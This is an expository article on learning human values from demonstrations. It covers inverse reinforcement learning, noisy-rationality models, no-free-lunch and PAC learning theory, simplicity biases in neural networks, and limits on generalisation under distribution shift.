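# Inductive biases for learning human values from demonstrations

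## What it means to learn values from demonstrations

In machine learning, learning values from demonstrations means trying to work out what a person wanted from a record of what they did in various situations. Engineers use the method to teach robots and self-driving cars tasks that are easier to show than to describe. Economists similarly try to infer people's preferences from their choices, and some AI safety researchers have hoped that a powerful system could learn in this way what people care about in general. Many different sets of values could have produced the same behaviour, so the system needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

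### States, actions and rewards

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state* s, such as a car waiting at a particular junction, and the agent picks an *action* a, such as turning right. *Transition* probabilities determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. A *reward function* R represents what the person values by assigning a number, R(s, a), to each state and action. For a driver, saving minutes might raise this number and scraping a door might lower it. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

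Rewards arrive over many steps, so the theory needs a way to add them up. The usual one multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 today. The value of a policy is the total it earns on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A related quantity, Q\*(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

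Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value under a given reward function R, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers R from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and two of its three algorithms take the complete policy as input. A real learner has only *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions that a person, the *demonstrator*, took in them. Most situations never appear in the recordings.

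### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations that skips the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, picks a model such as a neural network, and adjusts its parameters to make the predicted actions as close as possible to the expert's. But when the robot acts on these predictions, a small error takes it to a state slightly different from any in the recordings. The next error is likely to be larger there, and the robot drifts away from what the expert showed. An algorithm called DAGGER reduces the drift by having the expert say what to do in the states the robot reached when it ran, then retraining the model on the answers. It has proved effective, but it requires an expert to be available.

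Gammelli and colleagues contrast the two approaches with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy reproduces a right turn at one junction and can fail at a junction the expert never visited. An inverse reinforcement learner looks for what the expert's routes have in common, perhaps higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then plans its own route with those features in view. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w their weights. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the expert acts optimally, it follows that

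w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π.

Setting w = 0 satisfies this inequality, so the recordings are as consistent with a driver who cares about nothing as with a driver in a hurry.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got round the difficulty with an algorithm that can succeed without finding the true weights. It looks for a policy whose feature totals lie within a small distance ε of the expert's. For any weights of length at most 1, the values of the two policies then differ by at most ε, because

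|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

If the list of features covers what the expert wanted, the learner does about as well as the expert, but the reward weights w it learns may be wrong. That is good enough for a robot that only has to drive as the expert drives, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know w.

### Why anyone wants the reward

A preference for fast roads still applies in a new city, where a list of turns is useless. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining how a car could learn from human driving. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a reward can be transferred to a different agent, and that it remains a useful starting point when the new agent's problem differs slightly, for example by having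 extra states. This matters in robotics, where the demonstrator and learner usually have different bodies, because a robot that can't copy a movement may still be able to pursue the goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which inferred rewards guided self-driving vehicles through new environments.

However, a reward that fits the behaviour in one environment can lead to the wrong behaviour in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that rewards transfer when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. To save the expert's time, the method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations in those that would most reduce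 the remaining uncertainty. The paper reports that this requires far fewer demonstrations.

The other attraction is that a system could do better than the demonstrator. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, points out that imitation can at best match human performance. To exceed it, a system has to treat some of what the person did as a mistake. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on what data such learning needs, gives the example of someone who walks from A to B by the longer of two routes because they don't know about the shortcut. A system that copies them also takes the longer route. A system built on the correct assumption that the walker didn't know about the shortcut can infer that they wanted to reach B quickly, and take the shortcut itself. If the system is instead built on the assumption that the walker knew both routes, it will infer from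 the same recording that something along the longer route is rewarding.

### One task or everything a person values

Projects in this field differ enormously in how much they set out to learn. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes the two ends of the range in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the narrow end, a system learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them after the person's death. Shah's essay concerns the second project: learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, and have a more capable system maximise it. (For this purpose a utility function and a reward function do the same work.)

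Shah treats ambitious value learning as a way of defining good behaviour, and so assumes unlimited computing power and data, which could include placing people in simulated worlds with false memories and recording what they do. Even with these resources, there may be no single set of values to learn. Christiano doubts that there is a unified fact about what a person wants on questions such as how to weigh one's own welfare against other people's, where answers to simple questions are often inconsistent. A commenter on Shah's essay objected that different life experiences would give a person different values, so the simulations could not produce one complete and consistent set. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to reject every scheme that depends on a true human utility function. The commenter then proposed asking people how they want their lives to go while they work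 out their values. Shah answered that this also contains a model of human error, in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go.

The narrow project is more tractable, and Christiano argues that it can achieve more than it seems to. Without settling what anyone ultimately wants, a system could learn robust short-term aims, such as a user's wish to stay in control of the AI systems they deploy, or could help people deliberate with fewer errors. Christiano also grants the main worry, which is that a sufficiently clever machine will find plans no human would have thought of, and fixing errors that people readily recognise is not the same as judging such plans.

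The choice of project changes what counts as a good inductive bias. With a single task such as driving, an engineer can check whether the car drives well, and if it does, a false account of the driver's motives does no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this distinction explicitly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones if the purpose is imitation, but they must be if the purpose is to understand what the demonstrator wants. The ambitious project also needs answers mostly for cases where no one has yet acted, so there is little to check them against.

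### Excluding hypotheses and ranking them

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, use a small example to show why a learner needs a bias. The learner must predict which blocks will stay put on a table, after seeing only a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations, but they give opposite predictions for a small blue sphere. The observations don't favour either rule, so the learner needs some other basis, a bias, for choosing between them.

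A bias can exclude some hypotheses entirely. A learner whose vocabulary has no term for shape will never learn the rule about cubes, however many blocks it observes. A bias can also rank hypotheses, so that the learner tries some before others but can still reach them all. *How to Shift Bias* traces this distinction between exclusive and preferential bias to Rendell (1986), and measures the strength of a preference by how many examples it takes to overcome it.

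Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for ranking candidate solutions rather than excluding some of them, wherever possible, and uses curve fitting as an example. Exclusion would mean allowing only, say, parabolas. Ranking means allowing polynomials of high order, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, but penalising coefficients more heavily the higher the power of x they multiply. The fit is then a straight line if the data lie on one, and otherwise bends only as much as the data require. Wilson compared second-order polynomials with 15th-order polynomials, with and without the penalty, on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised version did as well as the others or better on every problem and with every amount of data.

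The advice to rank hypotheses rather than exclude them needs a qualification when the goal is to learn values. Evidence can overturn a ranking, but only where the hypotheses predict different behaviour. Two reward functions might lead the demonstrator to act identically in every situation. In that case, the one the learner initially ranked higher stays ahead by the same margin however many demonstrations the learner sees, so even a mild initial preference decides between them about as firmly as excluding one would.

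### Where the assumptions enter

To get from behaviour to reward, a learner needs a *behavioural model*, the assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy, mistakes included. Perfect optimality is one such rule, but a single slip contradicts it. The most common replacement is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value:

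P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

The sum is over all actions b in state s. β is the rationality coefficient, and 1/β is the *temperature*. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach optimality as β grows. At intermediate values, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a behavioural model, which maps reward to behaviour, so that the algorithm can infer the reward from observed behaviour.

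Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this rule as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person who, on average, comes within a fixed margin of the best available reward. Maximum entropy means that the rule assumes nothing else about the person. This is a reason to use the rule when we know nothing else, but we do know other things about people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but argues that noise cannot account for all the ways humans fail to act optimally, which is why some researchers model particular human biases instead.

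Jeon and colleagues combine the behavioural model with Bayes' rule. After the learner observes a choice c, its belief in a reward function r becomes

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r).

The first factor contains the assumptions about how the demonstrator makes decisions. These include the rule for noise, the value of β, and the set of options the demonstrator was choosing from. Nobody writes down this set for demonstrations, so the learner can get it wrong.

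The second factor, the prior, contains the assumptions about the values themselves. Abbeel and Ng assume that values are a weighted sum of known features, which is strict because a feature missing from the list can never receive any weight. *Data for IRL* suggests a less strict assumption, that people share many values, so what a system has inferred about others can serve as the prior for someone new.

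The *learning algorithm* also introduces assumptions. The exact update is often intractable, so researchers often settle for a single best-fitting reward function, which recent work represents with a neural network. When several reward functions fit equally well, the network's design and the training procedure determine which one is learned. These choices affect what the system infers about a person, even if an engineer made them for speed without considering human psychology.

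### Cake and salad

Suppose that a person picks cake over salad on 70% of evenings. There are two actions, and nothing carries over from one evening to the next, so only the rewards of the two dishes matter. Noisy rationality then reduces to

P(cake) = exp(β r_cake) / (exp(β r_cake) + exp(β r_salad)).

Dividing by the matching expression for salad leaves 0.7 / 0.3 = exp(β(r_cake − r_salad)). At temperature 1, β is also 1, and taking logarithms gives

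r_cake − r_salad = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

A home assistant that orders this person's dinner by cloning their behaviour would order cake on 70% of evenings. If it instead maximised the inferred reward, it would order cake every evening and treat the person's salads as mistakes.

The 70% is observed, and the logarithm follows by algebra if we assume that this person chooses by noisy rationality at temperature 1. More evenings would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but they would not test that assumption. If the person chose cake on 21 of 30 evenings, an approximate 95% interval for the difference in reward runs from 0.07 to 1.63. With 210 of 300, it runs from 0.60 to 1.09. Any split between the two dishes corresponds to some difference in reward, so no split could contradict the assumed rule.

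The calculation also assumed, less obviously, that salad was available every evening. If the kitchen had run out of salad on 12 of the 30 evenings, the person would have chosen freely on only 18, picking each dish nine times, and the inferred difference in reward would be zero. Another assumption was that the reward depended only on the dish, which would be wrong for someone who mainly likes variety.

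Most seriously, the person may prefer salad, all things considered, but give in to cake on most evenings. The record of choices would be the same, although the true difference in value would have the opposite sign, and an assistant serving this person's values would order salad. A learner also cannot rely on simplicity to separate values from lapses. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that when a system infers both together from behaviour, a bias towards simple joint explanations always allows degenerate answers.

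## Whether worst-case learning theorems apply to real training data

Before a system can work out why a person acts as they do, it has to learn what they do, including in situations missing from the recordings. Some of the best-known theorems about machine learning seem to rule out even this. They concern any function that a learner might try to learn from examples, so we can set rewards aside for now and treat the demonstrator's policy as one such function, with the action as its output, or *label*.

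### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a driver in a town with 20 junctions always turns the same way, left or right, at any given junction, and a learner has watched the driver at 10 of them. There are 2²⁰ possible policies, about a million, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these fit the observations. At each of the other junctions, 512 of the 1,024 turn left and 512 turn right, so a learner that treats all policies as equally likely can only guess which way the driver will turn.

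The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learning method. Suppose there are 2m possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and the learner gets m random examples. For any learner, there is a target function and a distribution of inputs on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof averages over all possible targets, with inputs drawn uniformly from the 2m points. The m examples cover at most half of the points, so a new input is unfamiliar with probability at least 1/2. On an unfamiliar input, half of the targets that fit the examples have the label 0 and half have the label 1, so any prediction is wrong for half of them. The learner's average error over all targets is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one target has an expected error of at least 1/4. If p is the probability that the error on this target exceeds 1/8, the expected error is at most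 p + (1 − p)/8, because no error is larger than 1. This bound must be at least 1/4, so p ≥ 1/7.

Course notes from the University of British Columbia arrive at the same fractions and connect the result to David Hume's problem of induction. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem, so people dispute only its relevance. In a version that David Wolpert proved in 1996, which counts errors only on inputs outside the examples, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy over all binary problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how strange that collection of problems is with a learner that sees a million 1s in a row and must still give 0 and 1 equal odds of coming next.

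*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) argues that the theorems assume a learner that works from data alone. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, which is a set of candidate functions chosen beforehand, and we can fairly ask them only to do as well as possible relative to that model. This standard doesn't settle which model to choose. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts this kind of relative justification but denies that any model has an absolute one.

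### How many examples a restricted class needs

The standard theory of guarantees relative to a model is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines it for a target function f from a known class and inputs drawn from an unknown distribution D. The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) when x is drawn from D. For every f in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with error at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky sample. The guarantee is *distribution-free* because it holds for any D, but it assumes that the training examples and the later test inputs come from the same D.

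For a finite class H, a short argument gives the number of examples. Let the learner output any hypothesis in H that fits all m of them. A hypothesis with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

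m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If ε = δ = 0.01, the learner is 99% sure of being right at least 99% of the time. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, m is (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, it is about 69,800. The larger class has 2⁹⁰⁰ times as many members but needs less than ten times as many examples, because each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis adds only about 69 examples. That is a small number per bit, but 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of plain text. A policy that took a million bits to describe would need some 69 million examples.

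The formula is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. For the class of all 2²⁰ policies in the town with 20 junctions, it gives a sample size of about 1,850. After that many examples, the learner will have watched the driver at nearly every junction that comes up with any frequency. Generalising from few examples requires a class much smaller than the set of all functions.

Many useful classes are infinite, and for these the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "turn left at every junction at least t kilometres from home" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single junction either label, but no such rule turns left at a near junction and right at a farther one. Up to constant factors, the VC dimension determines how many examples a distribution-free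 learner needs. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough, because for any sample size m the class can label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way, and the no-free-lunch proof applies to those inputs.

### Enough data and still no fast algorithm

The formula doesn't include the time the learner needs to find a hypothesis that fits. Trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them one by one would take far too long. Servedio explains that a modest number of examples is enough to learn any function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, but only if the learner has time for an exponentially long search.

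For some classes, the search is probably unavoidable. Kearns and Valiant showed this with public-key cryptography. Anyone with the public key can encrypt messages and so generate as many labelled examples of the decryption function as they like, each pairing a ciphertext with its message. An efficient learner could use these examples to learn to decrypt, so if the cryptosystem is secure, no efficient learner exists. Yet the secret key is a short description of the function, and the formula above implies that a manageable number of examples would be enough to identify it.

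The decryption functions in these proofs are unlikely to resemble anyone's driving. The inputs can be just as contrived. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that distribution-free hardness results often put their probability on a few carefully chosen inputs. More ordinary inputs can make learning easier. For example, Servedio discusses rules that give a positive label if every condition on at least one of several lists holds. When the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a list of 20 conditions holds about once in a million times, so the learner can ignore long lists and add little error. If an adversary picks the inputs, the long lists may often determine the label.

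*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves, under an assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm learns all depth-3 neural networks, even when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) reports that even very strong assumptions about the target network's weights don't make learning efficient if nothing is assumed about the inputs.

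Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, asked the same question about algorithms close to those that engineers use. Suppose first that the target is a small, well-behaved network with weights W\*, and the inputs can be anything. Shamir considers algorithms that are indifferent to invertible linear changes of the inputs, such as gradient descent preceded by a common step that standardises the data. Take a network that is hard to learn, with weights W. Some matrix M converts one set of weights into the other, so that the well-behaved network gives Mx the same label that the hard network gives x. An algorithm that could learn the well-behaved network on every input distribution could therefore learn the hard one too. So for each well-behaved target, there are inputs that defeat the algorithm. (Without some restriction on algorithms the claim would be false,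 since a program could simply have the target written into it.)

When the inputs come from a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian, gradient descent can fail to learn a rapidly repeating wave such as cos(2π w\*·x). Gradient descent starts from a guess at w\* and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Shamir proved that when w\* is long and points in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, this direction is almost the same whatever w\* is. The error is nearly flat except close to w\*, and the remaining slope is so small that rounding errors hide it, even with more data.

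Shamir concludes that explaining why networks train so well in practice requires assumptions about both the inputs and the target. The same applies to learning about people. Everyday situations are unlike a cryptographer's inputs, but training will succeed only if human behaviour also has a structure that training can find, and only evidence about human behaviour can show that it does.

### One distribution at a time

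PAC theory is pessimistic in another way. It lets the worst distribution change with the number of examples, whereas an engineer's source of data usually stays the same as the data set grows. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, fix the distribution first. A class is learnable at rate R in their sense if some learner satisfies, for every distribution that the class can fit,

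expected error after n examples ≤ C × R(cn),

where C and c may depend on the distribution. They proved that, for any class of at least three functions, the best possible rate is exponential (e^(−n)), linear (1/n), or arbitrarily slow. There is nothing in between.

For a finite class H, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples n. If ε is the smallest nonzero error of any hypothesis in H, the chance that a wrong hypothesis still fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. For rules with a cut-off at any real number, like the one about distance from home, the rate is linear, meaning the error falls as 1/n. The class of all functions is also learnable under mild conditions, in that the error approaches zero for each distribution, but it may do so arbitrarily slowly.

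Some classes that are not PAC learnable still have an exponential rate. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose that shop number k in a town sells k items, and that no two shops sell the same item. A customer uses only one shop and buys whichever of its items they like. The shops have no maximum size, so the VC dimension is unbounded. But the first purchase identifies the shop, and then at most 2^k possibilities remain. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three-way result to any fixed number of labels, which covers a person choosing among several actions.

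These rates don't help much in deciding whether to trust a system, though. The constant c might be one in a billion, and the learner doesn't know it. After 10,000 demonstrations, the theory implies that the error is falling but doesn't indicate how large it still is. Measuring the error requires testing the system on demonstrations it did not train on.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025, *Samplability makes learning easier*) weaken the worst case differently, by allowing only distributions that an efficient process could generate. They construct a class that needs exponentially many examples in the standard PAC model but that an algorithm can learn in polynomial time under this restriction. The class is hard to learn only because of a set of inputs that is nearly impossible to sample. An efficient process can produce points from this set that it has memorised, but it almost never finds others,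 so the learner only has to remember the points it sees.

The restriction is reasonable, since determining which junction a driver reaches next presumably doesn't require solving an intractable problem. But the no-free-lunch theorem still holds under it, because the proof draws inputs uniformly, and a uniform distribution is easy to generate. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the original theorem fails if the inputs have low Rényi entropy, which roughly means that a few of them recur often. A daily commute has this property, so a learner can predict most of it from memory. For junctions the driver seldom reaches, the learner still needs the target itself to follow some pattern.

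### Evidence that real data have a pattern

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real targets follow patterns, and that neural networks favour the right kind. They measure how patterned data is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. The chance that a uniformly random string has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most 2⁻¹⁹, about one in 500,000. So if a much shorter program can output the labels in a data set, we can be confident that they did not come from the uniform distribution over problems in Wolpert's theorem.

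A trained network can compress the labels in a dataset. Given the inputs, one can reconstruct the labels from the network and a list of corrections to its wrong predictions, and this list is short when the predictions are good. Goldblum and colleagues counted the bits needed for the network and the corrections, including the code, and compared the total with the bits needed to list the labels directly. The total was much smaller for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image datasets.

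Their other experiments tested which patterns neural networks are biased towards. They took tables on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are designed to use relationships between neighbouring pixels, but they predicted well even though those relationships were meaningless here. The team also generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so they ran a similar test on untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random weights. These also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

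Such a preference leads to a guarantee that works even when no hypothesis fits perfectly. If a hypothesis takes K bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Learning from human choices requires a bound of this kind, because people are inconsistent and no fixed rule matches everything they do. Allowing for that inconsistency greatly increases the number of examples needed. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, getting the last term down to 0.01 takes about 3.5 million examples, fifty times the 69,800 that sufficed when some hypothesis fitted exactly.

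### Simple in which language?

The weak point in the argument is the fixed programming language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well and gives 9. The first function belongs to a class of 361 straight lines, and the second to a class of 361 cubics that all begin x³ − 4x². Because the classes are the same size, counting hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. In a language that had x³ − 4x² built in, the cubic might be shorter to write than f(x) = x.

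Measures of complexity in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. The constant hardly matters for an enormous body of data, but it could decide which hypothesis counts as simplest when the data are a few thousand choices by one person. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that every predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some measure of description length. Calling a network biased towards simplicity is therefore informative only if we know the measure. Goldblum and colleagues' test of GPT-3 used the length of formulas built from addition, multiplication and integer division. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the networks' preference for simplicity as a substantive assumption about which models are good, and the choice of language as part of that assumption.

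Ebtekar and colleagues show that the preference's success on past problems doesn't by itself justify expecting it to work on new ones. The same counting proof applies when each past problem is treated as a single example and the next problem as the unfamiliar input. Evolution doesn't remove the difficulty either, because selection can build on an existing bias but can't create one. In their toy model, creatures survive each day only if they compute the right answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance on the next day's question.

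Their own proposal replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility. A hypothesis counts as simple if a short program can produce it given everything the learner already knows. They prove that another predictor can beat an ideal learner of this kind only to the extent that the predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. No computer can run the ideal learner, but the idea suits the study of people. A learner that already has extensive records of other drivers may be able to describe a new driver's habits in only a few words.

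Other researchers are trying to explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a common engineering practice, acts as a very strong prior for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a related result by Jacot, which links the size of the weights to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function, but they caution that practical training may not minimise the relevant quantity. They also cite a proof by Buzaglo and co-authors that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. If so, even a random search among settings that fit the data would tend to find a fairly simple function.

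### Predicting a person and knowing what they value

The worst-case theorems are therefore not much of an obstacle to predicting what people do. They show that a learner needs a bias, and the experiments suggest that ordinary networks have one that works well enough. Some of the evidence comes directly from human behaviour, because language models predict text well, and that text is a record of what people chose to write. But these results cover only the data that people have tried so far, and they measure average error on more data from the same source, so networks could still make serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Prediction accuracy is also limited. If the person who picks cake on 70% of evenings does so with no discernible pattern, even the best guess about tonight is wrong 30% of the time.

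None of these guarantees covers values. Error in PAC learning is how often predicted actions differ from actual ones. Suppose that each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses pairs a reward function with a behavioural model. After 69,800 examples, every pair that still fits will very probably predict at least 99% of the person's actions. But if someone eats cake every evening, a pair in which they prefer cake and a pair in which they prefer salad but always give in to temptation can both have zero error, and simplicity can't be relied on to choose between them. Observing more dinners wouldn't help either, whereas a learner that doesn't know which way the driver turns at the eleventh junction can go there and watch.

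## What the guarantees say about situations the examples did not cover

Suppose a learner is guaranteed to predict a driver's turns with at most 1% error on journeys like those it trained on, and snow covered 1% of the junctions in those journeys. The learner could meet this guarantee even if it was wrong at every snowy junction, as long as it was right at all the others. If engineers then used it in a mountain region in winter, where snow covers every junction, all its predictions would be wrong.

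### When the mix of situations changes

Write p(x) for how often situation x comes up in training, and q(x) for how often it comes up in use. If no situation is more than K times as common in use as in training, then q(x) ≤ K p(x). Summing over the situations that the learner gets wrong gives

error in use = Σ q(x) ≤ K × Σ p(x) = K × error on the training distribution.

With 1% error and K = 100, as in the snow example, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee at most 1% error in use, the learner would need an error of 0.01% on the training distribution. By the PAC formula, that takes about 7 million examples for a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, compared with 69,800 for an error of 1%. If a situation never came up in training, no finite K exists.

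The bound describes only the worst case, so the learner might still do well in snow. But better mathematics won't remove the factor. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies the prediction of numerical quantities and proves that, for a wide range of problems, no method can do much better in the worst case than one whose error bound grows with this ratio. The paper's near-optimal method penalises complicated functions. Minimising the training error within a fixed class of functions can be just as good when the mix of situations stays the same, but the paper shows that it can be strictly worse when the mix changes.

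These results assume that the right answer in each situation stays the same. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) weakens this slightly, requiring only the average answer to stay the same. With people, the assumption fails whenever the description of a situation omits something that matters to them. A driver may take a different turning when late for work, and if the recordings don't include the time pressure, even K = 1 gives no protection.

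A small K may not be enough either if no available rule is right everywhere. Suppose a learner must choose between a rule that is right only in town and one that is right only in the country, and it trains on equal amounts of town and country driving. If it will be used in only one of the two places, K is 2, but the learner can't tell which rule to pick. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers impossibility results of this kind, in which no amount of labelled training data makes up for having no sample of the new situations. In the example, the learner could pick the right rule from a few photographs of the new roads, even without a record of how the driver turned there.

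### Counting mistakes and choosing questions

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, compares three settings in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*. The *uniform convergence* setting is essentially PAC learning. Training and test examples come from the same distribution, so its guarantee, like PAC learning's, fails when the distribution changes.

*Online learning* doesn't need a fixed distribution. The learner makes a prediction, sees the right answer and moves on to the next situation, which an adversary may choose. Suppose it always follows the majority of the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. Each time it is wrong, it eliminates at least half of them. A learner that starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, one of them correct, therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes ever. Taylor objects that we don't know when these mistakes will happen, and one could fall on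 a decision that matters enormously.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) formalized this worry in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each decision carries some risk of irreparable harm, and the learner can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor's answer for one situation works nearly as well in similar ones. Even so, they proved that if the share of decisions the learner asks about shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

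The proof divides the situations into sections, where knowing the safe action in one section gives no clue about the others. Suppose a learner makes a million decisions spread evenly across 10,000 sections, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. If the learner asks 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. It will then take about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

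Plaut and colleagues also show that a learner can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient by asking for help in unfamiliar situations, provided the mentor's policy comes from a known class with finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated. This may take a very long time. When each situation takes n numbers to describe, their bound on the extra risk after T decisions falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). With n = 10, halving the bound takes about two million times as many decisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects.

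In *active learning*, the learner looks for situations where its remaining hypotheses disagree and asks about those. If each question splits the hypotheses in half, 1,000 questions are enough to find the right one among 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But questions that split the hypotheses this evenly may not exist. In Taylor's example, the class contains a base hypothesis h and many variants, each of which differs from h on a single input. If h is correct, each question rules out at most one variant. If a driver could face a million junctions, the learner would need a million questions to establish that there are no exceptions.

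Taylor wondered whether one could favour h because it is simpler, but didn't know if this would work. A rough calculation suggests that it helps only to a limited extent. Naming one of N junctions takes log₂N bits. Suppose that expressing "except at" takes c more, and that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability. Then each variant is 2^(−c)/N times as probable as h, and all N variants together are 2^(−c) times as probable, however large N is. With c = 10, the odds against an exception somewhere are about 1,000 to 1, provided that the prior describes people well.

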